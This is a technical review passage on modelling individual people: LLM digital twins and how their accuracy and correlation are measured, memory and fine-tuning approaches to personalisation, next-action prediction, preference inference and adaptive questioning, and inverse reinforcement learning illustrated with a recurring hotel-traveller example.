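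Peng, Gui and colleagues made that comparison on new material in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). They invited the same people back for 19 preregistered studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including whether someone would share a certain article, apply for a certain job or accept an algorithm in hiring. GPT-4.1, acting as each person's twin, answered the same questions.

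Their accuracy score gives partial credit for near misses. It is 1 minus the average miss divided by the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83, whereas the GSS test would have counted that answer as wrong. They also calculated the correlation between the twins' and the people's answers for each outcome.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
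|---|---|---|
| None, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, language model | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full twins beat random answers by 0.119, while a language model with no information about the person beats them by 0.105. The difference in accuracy between the full twins and the demographic ones isn't statistically significant. The correlation is clearly higher for the full twins, but at 0.197 it explains only about 4% of the differences between people.

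The full twins' answers also differed less from one another than real people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a full twin's answer was 13% of the scale away from the demographic twin's answer and 25% away from the real person's.

### Why accuracy and correlation give different pictures

Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference between correlation and accuracy with two people who have similar demographics. One answers 2 out of 7 when asked how little control they feel they have, and the other answers 4. The demographic twins both answer 3, so each misses by one point. The full twins answer 3 and 5, which raises the correlation because they put the two people in the right order, but accuracy is unchanged because each twin still misses by one point.

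Conversely, a system can have a low average error without distinguishing people at all. Most people are fairly close to average on most scales, so a twin that always gives the average answer rarely misses by much. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested for this problem in language models that predicted people's personality scores from text those people had written. It checked the predictions for people with unusually high or low scores separately, and concludes that "low average error is not, by itself, evidence of individualized behavior". In many of its tests, the models' predictions stayed close to what they would have predicted for anyone. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, and only for some traits.

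A correlation can mislead as well if it runs across questions instead of across people. Suppose two travellers rate how much three things matter to them in a hotel, from 0 to 10, and a system gives both of them the same generic twin:

| | Clean room | Breakfast | Minibar |
|---|---|---|---|
| First traveller | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| Second traveller | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Twin of both | 9 | 6 | 2 |

Across the three questions, the twin's ratings correlate with each traveller's at more than 0.97, even though the twin contains no information about either traveller. It scores well because nearly everybody cares more about a clean room than about a minibar. Its ratings can't be used to tell which traveller cares more on any single question.

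Park and colleagues used the correlation across questions for their main personality and game results, and in 2026 they published the other kind too. The difference is large:

| | Across one person's answers | Across people |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, interview twins | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Personality traits, people's own retest | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Games, interview twins | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Games, demographic twins | 0.56 | 0.04 |
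| Games, people's own retest | 0.90 | 0.44 |

In the games, the demographic twins do better than the interview twins on the first measure and worse on the second. A system's score on the first measure depends mainly on how well it predicts which games lead people in general to choose larger amounts.

People's inconsistency explains only part of the low correlation across people in the games. With a retest correlation of 0.44, a system that knew each person's typical choice could reach at most about √0.44, or 0.66, while the interview twins reached 0.11.

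An assistant that ranks hotels for one traveller needs to put her options in the right order, so it is sensible to measure correlation across questions. But if the correlation is no higher than a generic ranking would get, the assistant has learned only what travellers like in general.

### Why the two teams' results differ

The main reason is probably how closely the information about each person relates to the test questions. In the GSS test, a twin might have to predict whether someone thinks sex before marriage is wrong when it already has the person's view on sex between teenagers. The interviews also covered politics, religion and work, central topics of the GSS. Twin-2K-500 contains many personality and reasoning tests, but these have little to do with whether someone will share a particular article.

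Both teams also used decision trees, which are a useful check because they don't depend on what a language model has read. On the GSS, trees given people's other answers scored 72.6%, about ten points more than trees given only demographic facts. On the new outcomes, Peng and colleagues found that the 500 answers improved the trees' accuracy only marginally, and that the trees' correlation stayed below 0.29 even after training on 650 people's answers to each outcome. The twins' correlation matched that of trees trained on about 180 people. So the twins used the data reasonably well, but the data contained little information about these outcomes.

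The results from the economic games support the same conclusion. The games were the part of the GSS team's test furthest from the interviews, and their correlation across people was even lower than the 0.197 the other team found.

The type of information matters less. Accuracy on the GSS was almost identical with interviews (69.4%) and survey answers (69.3%), though interviews were better for predicting people's background and work, and survey answers were better for predicting their attitudes.

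Leakage may also have raised scores in the earlier tests. Leakage occurs when a language model's training data includes the test material or research about it. Researchers have published GSS results for decades, so a model could have learned which answers tend to go together, although its training data can't have included these participants' answers. Peng and colleagues found signs of leakage in their experiments on the default effect, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option. The twins showed a strong effect in a famous published version of the experiment and none in a newly designed one. Leakage would mostly improve predictions about people in general, so it explains high scores better than it explains the nine points that the interviews added.

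The choice of language model seems to explain little. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the dataset. The best overall results still came from ordinary GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its answers turned down, which reached an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232. Opus 5.5 is newer than all of these and might do somewhat better on the same outcomes, but it can't recover information that the 500 answers don't contain.

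Twins can reflect the individual when they have information relevant to the question. On the GSS, the Opus 5.5 twins with interviews and survey answers agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a generic twin 64% of the time. The demographic twins agreed more often with the generic twin (75%) than with the person (61%).

### Attempts to use the information better

If most of the 500 answers are irrelevant to any given question, a system could try to select the few that matter. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) does this with Twin-2K-500. Its program identifies the traits and considerations that the answer to a new question might depend on, then searches the person's earlier answers for evidence about them. Each prediction is easier to check because a reader can see which earlier answers it relied on. However, the length of the record doesn't seem to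 be the main obstacle to accurate prediction. When Peng and colleagues replaced the full record of about 128,000 characters with a summary a tenth as long, the twins performed about the same.

Twins could also use existing records. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) builds them from socio-economic surveys that follow the same people over time and cover topics such as employment, family, household equipment and use of time. The paper uses these surveys because companies already hold similarly patchy information from loyalty programmes and repeated surveys. An assistant's record of bookings and requests is probably more like this than like a two-hour interview.

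Some researchers care less about predicting individuals than about using twins to replace some of the people in a survey or experiment. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) separates the question of whether twins behave like people from whether their answers can statistically stand in for human ones. The results so far are reason for caution. In the 19 new studies, the twins' average answer differed from the people's average by 0.35 standard deviations, which makes the twins' average roughly as good as asking ten people. Park and colleagues' twins exaggerated experimental effects about fivefold, even when given interviews and survey answers, so a researcher who planned a study from those effects would recruit far too few participants.

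### Baselines for a claim of individual prediction

A developer who claims that a system predicts particular people should report both its accuracy and its correlation across people for each question. The system should also beat these simpler methods on the same questions:

- **The most common answer.** On the GSS this was right 59.3% of the time.
- **The same language model with no information about the person.** In the 19 new studies it had an accuracy of 0.734, against 0.748 for the full twins.
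- **The same model with demographic facts.** These gave 60.4% on the GSS and 0.746 in the new studies.
- **A standard statistical model trained on other people's answers to the same question.** This applies only where such answers exist. On the GSS it reached 72.6%.
- **The person's own last answer, or their most frequent one.** This applies when the person has faced the question before. On the GSS the last answer was right 79.5% of the time after two weeks, more than any of the twins managed.

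## Learning about one person from repeated interaction

An assistant that deals with the same traveller for months keeps adding to its record of her choices. How much each new observation helps depends on how much her behaviour varies from one occasion to the next.

### How much weight to give a person's own record

Suppose observers rate how talkative the traveller is in three meetings, and her scores average 8 out of 10, while people in general average 5. A forecast of 8 for the next meeting relies too heavily on three noisy occasions, and a forecast of 5 ignores them. Partial pooling blends the two. After n observations, the best weight on the person's own average is

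w = n / (n + k), where k = within-person variance / between-person variance

In the earlier talkativeness example, with its ICC of 0.27, the variance was 3.65 within people and 1.35 between them, so k is 3.65 / 1.35, or about 2.7. The population average therefore counts for as much as 2.7 observations of the person. After three meetings the weight is 3 / 5.7, or 0.53. The forecast for the traveller is then 0.53 × 8 + 0.47 × 5, or about 6.6.

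The same variances give the typical size of the errors that remain:

| Observations of the person | Weight on own average | Error about the person's true average | Error about the next act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.16 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 2.07 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 1.98 |
| 30 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 1.94 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 | 1.91 |

Thirty observations of a person remove about 70% of the error in estimating their average, but only 13% of the error in predicting what they will do next.

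The formula assumes that the person doesn't change and that the occasions are independent. The assistant learns less from ten dinners in one stressful week than from ten spread over a year. If the traveller behaves differently on business trips and family holidays, the assistant has to count the two separately. After forty business trips and one holiday, it has only one observation of her on holiday, which gets a weight of 0.27 if k is the same.

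Partial pooling is a simple case of Bayesian updating, which starts from a belief about people in general and revises it after each observation. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) studies this updating with a travel task. In each round, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user prefers. The ideal assistant keeps a probability for every set of preferences the user might have and updates these probabilities after each round.

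Language models don't do this arithmetic reliably unless they reason step by step. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compared models' stated probabilities with the correct ones in two tasks, neither of which involved learning about a user. Without reasoning, the models' probabilities were far off after only a few experiments, and using them cut success on the final task by at least 30%. Reasoning narrowed the gap considerably. So a model with three of the traveller's bookings in its prompt may give them far too much or far too little weight.

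### Prompt, memory or weights

A language model has no information about its user at the start of a conversation unless a developer provides it. The simplest way to do this is to put the user's whole history in the prompt. This loses no detail, and the model can immediately use a fact the user mentioned a minute ago. But longer prompts cost more, and models make worse use of the information in them.

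Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Personalization*, compared this approach with a written memory, in which a program stores notes outside the model and fetches the ones that seem relevant. They used benchmarks that ask questions about long conversations. The share of correct answers was:

| Model | LongMemEval, whole history | LongMemEval, memory | BEAM-1M, whole history | BEAM-1M, memory |
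|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 82% | 51% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 75% | 38% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 83% | 40% | 73% |

Shao and colleagues explain that LongMemEval's conversations fit into the models' prompts, while BEAM-1M's run to about a million tokens (word fragments). Length can't be the whole explanation, because memory also performed better on a version of BEAM with about 100,000 tokens. The kind of question probably matters too.

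A written memory can hold the user's past items word for word or a model's notes on them. *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026) found that retrieving past items word for word is hard to improve on. For example, a user's old ratings show exactly how generous the user is with high scores, which a written profile usually leaves out.

Memory fails when the search misses the relevant item. Xiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AlpsBench*, a benchmark built from 2,500 real conversations between people and chatbots. As they increased the number of irrelevant memories to 1,000, the rate of finding the right one fell to 21% for a standard keyword search and 49% for a search by similarity of meaning. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-v3.2 found it about 95% of the time by reading the whole list, which a search is meant to avoid.

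Memory also fails when the notes are bad. One system, EverMemOS, captured 93% of the personal facts that annotators had identified in the conversations, but only 5% of its notes matched one of those facts. Mem0 had the best balance between the two measures. It captured 69% of the facts, and 45% of its notes matched one.

The information worth recording differs between users, so Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize*, train a memory system with one set of rules for everybody and extra rules for users whom the shared rules serve poorly. This resembles partial pooling, except that a threshold determines whether a user gets personal rules at all.

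The remaining option is to change the model itself. As *Fast and Accurate* (2026) describes it, the developer keeps the shared model fixed and trains a small set of additional parameters on one user's history. These parameters take up no room in the prompt, and training can pick up patterns spread over thousands of records. According to *Fints* (2025), the drawbacks are that each user must supply a lot of data, the system must store and load separate parameters for everyone, and it adapts slowly when someone's interests change. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) adds another drawback, the computation needed to train from scratch for each new user.

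Personal weights can also learn the wrong thing about a person. In *From Retrieval to Weights*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) collected the web pages in 150 people's Google search histories and trained a separate set of parameters on each person's pages. Each model predicted new pages from its own person's history better than pages from other people's. The researchers then gave the models 36 multiple-choice knowledge questions that the participants had also answered. The personal models matched their person's answers no more often than the model without this training did (33% against 34%). When a participant had chosen a wrong answer, training made the model less likely to choose that answer.

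The models had learned some of what was on the pages, which isn't the same as what the person remembered. Retrieving passages from them didn't help either. The base model was tiny and answered only about a third of the questions correctly, compared with about two thirds for the participants, so a larger model might do better. But an assistant trained on everything a traveller has read about hotels would have a similar problem, because she may have read a lot about places she would never book.

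### Predicting the next few minutes of phone use

*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, March 2026) introduced LongNAP, a system that learns from one person's behaviour to predict what they will do next on their phone. It combines memory with weights specific to that person.

The data came from an earlier project that recorded volunteers' screens. Shaikh and colleagues selected 20 people who used their phones for at least an hour every day over four weeks in March and April 2021. A vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, turned 1.9 million screenshots into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions, covering 1,837 hours of use. LongNAP takes the last 16 actions as input and predicts the next 8, which span about two minutes of phone use.

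Each prediction has two stages:

1. The model writes down what it thinks the person is doing and uses this text to search a memory of its own earlier notes about the person.
2. It reads the notes it has found, revises its reasoning and predicts the next actions.

In one example, a researcher has just read critical reviews of a paper. The model first predicts that the researcher may revise the paper. The memory contains notes that this researcher puts off writing, likes the messaging app Slack and delegates work to coauthors, so the model instead predicts that the researcher will look at the experiment dashboard and then message the coauthors.

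Nobody has to label the data, because each prediction can be compared with what the person does next. In training, LongNAP makes four attempts at each prediction. Another language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, scores each attempt from 0 to 1 for its similarity to what happened next. Reinforcement learning then makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely, and the note that led to the best attempt goes into the memory.

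Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate LongNAP for each person on the first two weeks, used the third to tune it, and tested it on the fourth. All the methods below had access to the last 16 actions:

| Method | Average similarity score |
|---|---|
| LongNAP | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash with retrieved history | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash without it | 0.26 |
| LongNAP's base model, ordinary fine-tuning on the person | 0.21 |
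| LongNAP's base model with retrieved history | 0.20 |
| LongNAP's base model without it | 0.18 |

LongNAP did best for all 20 people, even though its base model, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, is small and was already old in 2026. Neither giving the untrained models access to the person's history nor ordinary fine-tuning helped much. The gain came from training the model to use the history. Removing the memory search for five of the people lowered LongNAP's average score for them from 0.38 to 0.32, though it made almost no difference for two of the five.

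Some people were much easier to predict than others, with individual scores ranging from 0.30 to 0.46. One of the two most predictable people used the phone almost exclusively to fill in online surveys, and Gemini scored 0.42 for this person without any training.

LongNAP's predictions are usually wrong. Only 17.1% scored 0.5 or more, the level at which Shaikh and colleagues consider a prediction well aligned with what the person did. When the model made 20 attempts, at least one reached that level 36.3% of the time. The researchers measured confidence by how closely 20 attempts agreed with one another. Among the most confident tenth of predictions, 25.9% were well aligned, so an assistant that acted only on these would still do the wrong thing about three times out of four.

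To test LongNAP on new people, Shaikh and colleagues trained one model on ten users and applied it to five others. The new users still had their own searchable memories, but the model's weights contained nothing about them. LongNAP averaged 0.26 for these five, against 0.23 for Gemini with retrieved history, and for two of them it was no better than Gemini. Separate models trained on each of the same five people averaged 0.38. The two tests didn't use identical data, but a difference this large suggests that much of what LongNAP learns is specific to the person. Neither version trains on other people first and then on the individual, which would combine the two sources as partial pooling does.

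### What the similarity score measures

The judge rates how similar two sequences are overall, so a score of 0.38 doesn't mean that 38% of the predicted actions were correct. In one example, the user switched back and forth between a video of a cricket match and charts of an experiment. A prediction with the same switching but different clicks scored 0.72. A prediction that the user would browse cricket videos, look up fixtures and check email, without opening the charts, scored 0.15. At around 0.5, the main activity is right but the details or the order may be wrong.

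Perfect scores are rare even for descriptions of past activity. Shaikh and colleagues recorded three computer sessions, wrote their own descriptions of them, and had the judge compare these with automatic descriptions. The automatic descriptions made from screenshots alone averaged 0.60. A forecast score of 0.38 looks more impressive compared with 0.60 than with a perfect 1, although the two tests aren't strictly comparable.

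Using this judge also favours LongNAP somewhat, because the same judge supplied its reward in training and the other methods had no chance to adapt to it. As a check, two of the researchers compared pairs of predictions themselves. They preferred LongNAP's prediction in 79% of its pairings, and preferred the prediction from Gemini with retrieved history in 59% of its pairings. So LongNAP's lead doesn't come only from being trained on the judge's scores. The comparison still lacks a useful baseline that simply predicts people will continue what they had been doing for the last two minutes.

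For an assistant, the more serious problem is that the score counts routine steps as well as the choice that matters. A prediction that the traveller will open a booking site, compare three rooms and pay could score well even if the predicted hotel is wrong.

A correct prediction may not help her either. Shaikh and colleagues point out that someone who habitually procrastinates may not want an assistant that helps them procrastinate. LongNAP's reward depends only on what people do, so its training does not distinguish habits they like from habits they are trying to break.

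### Remembering a stated preference and inferring an unstated one

Conversations contain more direct evidence of what people want, because users sometimes say it. Systems are better at remembering that a user has asked for quiet hotels than at inferring that preference from remarks about tiredness.

Xiao and colleagues asked models to list the personal information in each AlpsBench conversation, including both what users had stated directly and what they had only implied. The models found these shares of it:

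| Model | Stated directly | Implied |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54% | 47% |
| Qwen3-max | 44% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55% | 0.3% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 19% | 3% |

The gap is small for the stronger models and very large for the weaker ones, so newer models may have narrowed it further. Human readers also disagree about what a conversation reveals. Two annotators' agreement was only 0.76 on a combined measure of completeness and accuracy, and the best model, DeepSeek, scored 0.67. DeepSeek's small lead over the other models means little, because it also judged the models' answers and proposed the items that the annotators checked.

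Han and colleagues found the same gap on PrefEval, a benchmark that places a preference among unrelated turns of conversation. Their system answered 89% of questions correctly when the preference was explicit and 69% when it was implicit. A model with 7 billion parameters, given the whole history in its prompt instead, scored 32% and 26%.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, varied how openly users express themselves. Their benchmark, RealPref, has 100 invented users with 1,300 preferences. A user might reveal a preference for quiet hotels in four ways:

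- by stating it outright;
- by mentioning it in passing while discussing a trip;
- through irony or a rhetorical question, such as "who needs sleep when there's a nightclub downstairs?";
- through experiences spread over several conversations, such as a complaint about one hotel and praise for another, without ever stating it.

Scores for open-ended answers fell as the preferences became less explicit and as Guo and colleagues lengthened the history from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. With histories of the same length, models did worse when more unrelated conversation separated the last clue from the question. The declines were steepest for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, apparently because most of the other models seldom used the preferences in any form.

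Part of the problem was that models didn't use the preferences already in their context. At 142,000 tokens, a one-sentence reminder to consider the user's past preferences helped the GPT-5 models about as much as retrieving the relevant passages. Retrieval worked better only at 247,000 tokens. So a model that fails to follow a preference may still be able to find it in its context.

Models with a memory can also use it too much. One AlpsBench task tests whether an assistant separates facts about the user from role-play. For example, if a middle-aged professional once pretended to be a student in a game, the assistant shouldn't put the student's details on the user's CV. GPT-4.1-mini with the conversation in its prompt passed 26% of these tests. All seven memory systems built on it did worse, and six of them also lowered its score for using real facts about the user. The seventh, EverMemOS,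 raised that score from 41% to 72% but passed 17% of the role-play tests.

In these benchmarks, a careful reader could infer even the unstated preferences from the text. The forty hotel bookings are a harder problem, because no reader could learn from them that the traveller likes quiet rooms.

### Asking instead of waiting

Learning from behaviour is slowest when the user is new. Shao and colleagues tested an assistant called Coco, which watches a person's screen and decides when to offer help. Ten people used it for a week, and it revised its instructions in response to their reactions. Its score, which falls when it interrupts unhelpfully or when the user has to ask for help, rose from 0.20 to 0.52 out of 1. But on the first day, six of the ten received no suggestion they found helpful. Shao and colleagues also didn't compare Coco with a version that didn't adapt to the individual, so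 some of the improvement may have come from learning what almost anyone would want.

An assistant can ask questions instead, but new users won't answer many, so it has to choose them well. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, developed a method called CAPE for this. It works as follows:

1. Before meeting the user, it learns from other people's complete preference profiles which preferences tend to go together.
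2. It starts with the population's preferences as its guess about the new user.
3. It picks the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty about the user the most.
4. It updates its predictions about every preference, including those it hasn't asked about, and returns to step 3 until it has asked five questions.

Suppose 40% of travellers care mainly about rest and 60% mainly about price. In the first group, 90% want a quiet room and 80% want a late checkout. In the second, the figures are 30% and 20%. Before we ask a new traveller anything, the chance that she wants a late checkout is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44%. If she says she wants a quiet room, the chance that she cares mainly about rest rises from 40% to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.18) = 67%, and the chance that she wants a late checkout rises to 60%. We would learn little by asking whether she wants a clean room, since nearly everyone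 does.

Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on how people like an assistant to explain its answers, for instance formally or with humour. They used simulated users and questions from four fields. On their scale, 0% is an answer written without any information about preferences and 100% is one written with the user's full profile:

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
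| Language model told to ask good questions | 22% | 29% | 31% | 18% |
| Model trained to ask by reinforcement learning | 71% | 76% | 71% | 55% |
| Population average, no questions | 73% | 74% | 82% | 72% |
| CAPE, five questions | 77% | 80% | 87% | 78% |

CAPE outperformed the reinforcement-learning model in every field, although it has about 12,000 parameters and the other model has 8 billion. It reached the same score with between 2.5 and more than 15 times fewer questions. When two users answered a question differently, CAPE gave them different next questions 39–62% of the time. The reinforcement-learning model did so at most 28% of the time, and in mathematics it asked everyone the same questions.

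But most of CAPE's score comes from knowing what people in general want. Predicting the population average scores about 75% across the four fields without any questions, and five questions add about five points. Choosing the questions well adds even less. Five well-chosen questions closed 24% of the gap between the population average and full knowledge of the user, while five random ones closed 21%. The learned links between preferences matter more, since without them further questions hardly improved on the population average.

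Real users would probably be harder to learn about than the simulated ones, which had fixed preferences and reported them consistently. Real people sometimes form a preference only when asked, and may give a different answer if the question is worded differently.

Still, a question can provide evidence that waiting never would. The traveller's business bookings can't reveal which hotel she would choose with her own money, but she could simply say. CAPE chooses what to ask from a fixed set of preferences, so it would find this out only if someone had included the right question.

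## Inferring a reward function from choices and from stated goals

The traveller's bookings, instructions and answers to questions are evidence about what she wants. With a choice model, an assistant can apply Bayes' rule to a list of candidate reward functions, raising the probability of those under which her behaviour was more likely.

### Two hypotheses about one traveller

Suppose the traveller is spending her own money and chooses between a quiet hotel and a central one on each of four nights. The assistant starts with equal probabilities for two hypotheses, that the quiet hotel is worth 1 more to her than the central one or that it is worth 1 less. With the softmax rule and β = 1, she takes the hotel she prefers with probability e / (e + 1), or 73%, and the other 27% of the time.

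Each night at the quiet hotel therefore multiplies the odds that she prefers quiet by 0.73 / 0.27, which is e, or about 2.7. Each night at the central hotel divides the odds by the same number. If she picks the quiet hotel three times and the central one once, the odds are

e³ / e = e² ≈ 7.4

to 1, and the probability that she prefers quiet is 7.4 / 8.4, or 0.88.

The same four nights give a probability of 0.73 if β = 0.5 and 0.98 if β = 2, so an assistant that overestimates how consistent she is will be too sure of its conclusion. If it assumed she was perfectly consistent, it couldn't reach a conclusion, because the night at the central hotel would rule out one hypothesis and the remaining three nights would rule out the other.

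The result also depends on which hypotheses we include. If we add a third, that she is indifferent, and give all three equal prior probabilities, the probability that she prefers quiet falls from 0.88 to 0.58, and the probability that she is indifferent is 0.34.

### Choices that affect later choices

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) applies this reasoning to sequences of actions. The earliest methods, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, took optimal behaviour as their input and returned a single reward function. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allowed for mistakes and computed a probability for every candidate reward function. For a candidate R, the probability of the observed choices is

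P(choices | R) = Π [ exp(βQ*(sᵢ, aᵢ)) / Σ exp(βQ*(sᵢ, b)) ]

Here Q*(s, a) is the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The product runs over the observed choices, and each sum runs over all the actions b available at the time. Multiplying by the prior probability of R gives the posterior, up to a constant.

On the night when the traveller is one stay short of a free night at a hotel chain, the prospect of that free night adds 2.7 to the chain's total. Suppose she values either the chain's rooms or a rival's at 5, and the other's at 4. She books the chain with probability 98% if she prefers its rooms and 85% if she prefers the rival's, so a booking at the chain multiplies the odds that she prefers its rooms by only 1.15. On a night with no free stay in prospect, it would multiply them by 2.7. If she gives up the free night and books the rival,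 that would multiply the odds that she prefers the rival's rooms by 6.4.

There are too many possible reward functions to list, so Ramachandran and Amir draw a sample. Their program starts with a random reward function and computes the best policy for it. It then proposes a small change to the function, and accepts or rejects it depending on how well the new version explains the choices compared with the old one. After many steps, the program has visited each reward function roughly in proportion to its posterior probability.

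The prior can include general knowledge about the task. If most states probably don't matter to the person, the prior should favour rewards near zero. In a planning task with a few goals, it should favour rewards that are either very low or very high. In tests on simulated agents, with 10 to 1,000 states, the average of the sampled reward functions was closer to the true reward function than the one Ng and Russell's algorithm produced.

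Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person isn't exploring and follows the same policy throughout. A traveller who books an unfamiliar hotel to find out what it is like breaks the first assumption, and the method would wrongly take her booking as evidence that she likes it.

### Matching the features of whole routes

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled whole routes instead of single actions. They describe a driver's route by counts of its features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and give each feature a weight θ. The probability of a route is

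P(route) = exp(θ·f(route)) / Z(θ)

where f(route) is the list of counts, θ·f(route) is the route's total reward, and Z(θ) is the sum of the numerator over all possible routes.

This formula follows from choosing the probability distribution over routes with the highest entropy among the many that would reproduce the drivers' average feature counts. That distribution is the most evenly spread of them, so it includes no preferences beyond those needed to match the averages.

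To find the weights, a program repeatedly adjusts them in the direction of the gradient:

gradient = average observed feature counts − average counts the model expects

In the four-night hotel example, let the only feature be whether the hotel is quiet. The observed average is 0.75. With a weight of 0, the model predicts an average of 0.5, so the gradient is 0.25 and the weight should go up. A weight of 0.25 raises the prediction to 0.56, which is still too low. The gradient reaches zero at a weight of about 1.1, where the model predicts three quiet nights in four.

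On a road network, each round of fitting has three steps:

1. Starting from the destination and working backwards, the program adds up exp(θ·f) over all the routes from each junction. This gives the probability of every turn.
2. Starting from the origin and working forwards, it computes how often drivers would use each road.
3. It compares the expected feature counts with the observed ones and adjusts the weights.

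The maximum-entropy and Bayesian methods can give different predictions even with the same rewards. If three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road, the maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The Bayesian model compares only the options at each junction, so it gives one half to the separate route and one quarter to each of the others. Ziebart and colleagues consider this a flaw, because equally good routes should be equally likely. But an even split isn't always realistic. If two of the routes differ only in which side of a traffic island they pass, most drivers would think of them as a single route.

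Ziebart and colleagues tested the models on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the rest from their start and end points:

| Method | Share of the distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Junction-by-junction model, as in Bayesian IRL | 77.3% | 50.4% |
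| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Rawat and Rust overstate this result by describing it as nearly 80% of paths predicted correctly. The 79% is a share of distance, and only about half of the predicted routes were nearly the same as the real ones.

The weights describe what the 25 drivers valued on average. Ziebart and colleagues write that observing a single user would make it easy to personalise route recommendations, but they didn't test this.

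### The same model in economics

Economists had developed much the same method, called dynamic discrete choice, two decades earlier. In 1987 John Rust extended McFadden's random utility model to people who plan ahead. Rawat and Rust show that fitting such a model by maximum likelihood gives the same feature-matching condition as maximum-entropy IRL. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) calls the two "the same mathematical object".

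Strictly, the equivalence holds for the version of the method that Ziebart and colleagues published in 2010. The 2008 version does not separate randomness in the world from randomness in the person's choices, which makes people look too fond of risk when outcomes are uncertain.

Both fields value a situation by the same equation:

V(s) = log Σ exp( r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] )

Here r is the reward for action a, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, and the sum runs over the available actions. If the traveller can choose between two hotels, each worth 1, and nothing follows, then V = log(2e), or about 1.69. Economists would attribute the extra 0.69 to her hidden reasons. On any given night something will favour one of the hotels, so having a choice is worth more than having either one alone. In Bayesian IRL the value is 1, because the model treats the variation in her choices as error.

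*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* presents a method, drawn from the link with economics, that infers rewards in two steps. A classifier first learns how likely the person is to take each action in each situation. Regressions then turn the logarithms of these probabilities into rewards. Many reward functions would produce the same choices, so inferring rewards, unlike predicting behaviour, requires the analyst to fix part of the answer in advance, for instance by setting the reward for doing nothing to zero. In simulations, the method recovered rewards more accurately than an earlier one built on the same idea, and it was more stable when there were many possible actions.

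Rawat and Rust also describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues on readers who pay for serialised fiction by the episode. The study used neural networks to estimate readers' rewards from the text of the chapters, set the reward for quitting to zero, and then simulated different prices. In the simulations, making the weaker episodes free and charging for the most engaging ones kept people reading and raised revenue, so an estimate of what readers want can benefit the seller as well as the reader.

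### What Google Maps learned from 110 million trips

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) reports the largest published use of IRL on real behaviour, a reward function with 360 million parameters fitted to 110 million trips. Most of the parameters adjust the reward for individual stretches of road, and a neural network scores general properties such as distance, speed limit and surface.

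A reward function has a practical advantage over a policy here because Google can compute a score for every road segment once, store it, and answer each request with a fast search for the best route. A learned policy would have to compute every turn again for each request.

The usual summary is that IRL improved route quality by 16–24%. This is a relative gain in the share of trips on which the top recommendation exactly matches the route the person took:

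| Method | Cars, worldwide | Mopeds and scooters, nine urban areas |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 38.9% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.8% | 44.8% |
| IRL | 49.6% | 55.6% |

An increase from 42.8% to 49.6% is large for a service that engineers had already hand-tuned, although about half of the car trips still don't match the model's prediction. "Route quality" here means how well the model predicts behaviour. Barnes and colleagues didn't ask drivers whether they preferred the new routes. The trips also came from people using navigation, many of whom were presumably following a route the app suggested.

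One of their examples shows how a reward function can absorb things unrelated to preferences. The map wrongly marked a road in Nottingham as private because it has a gate, which is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned a large bonus for that stretch. The bonus compensates for the error in the map. It improves recommendations as long as the error remains, but if someone corrected the map and left the bonus in place, the model would send too many people through the gate.

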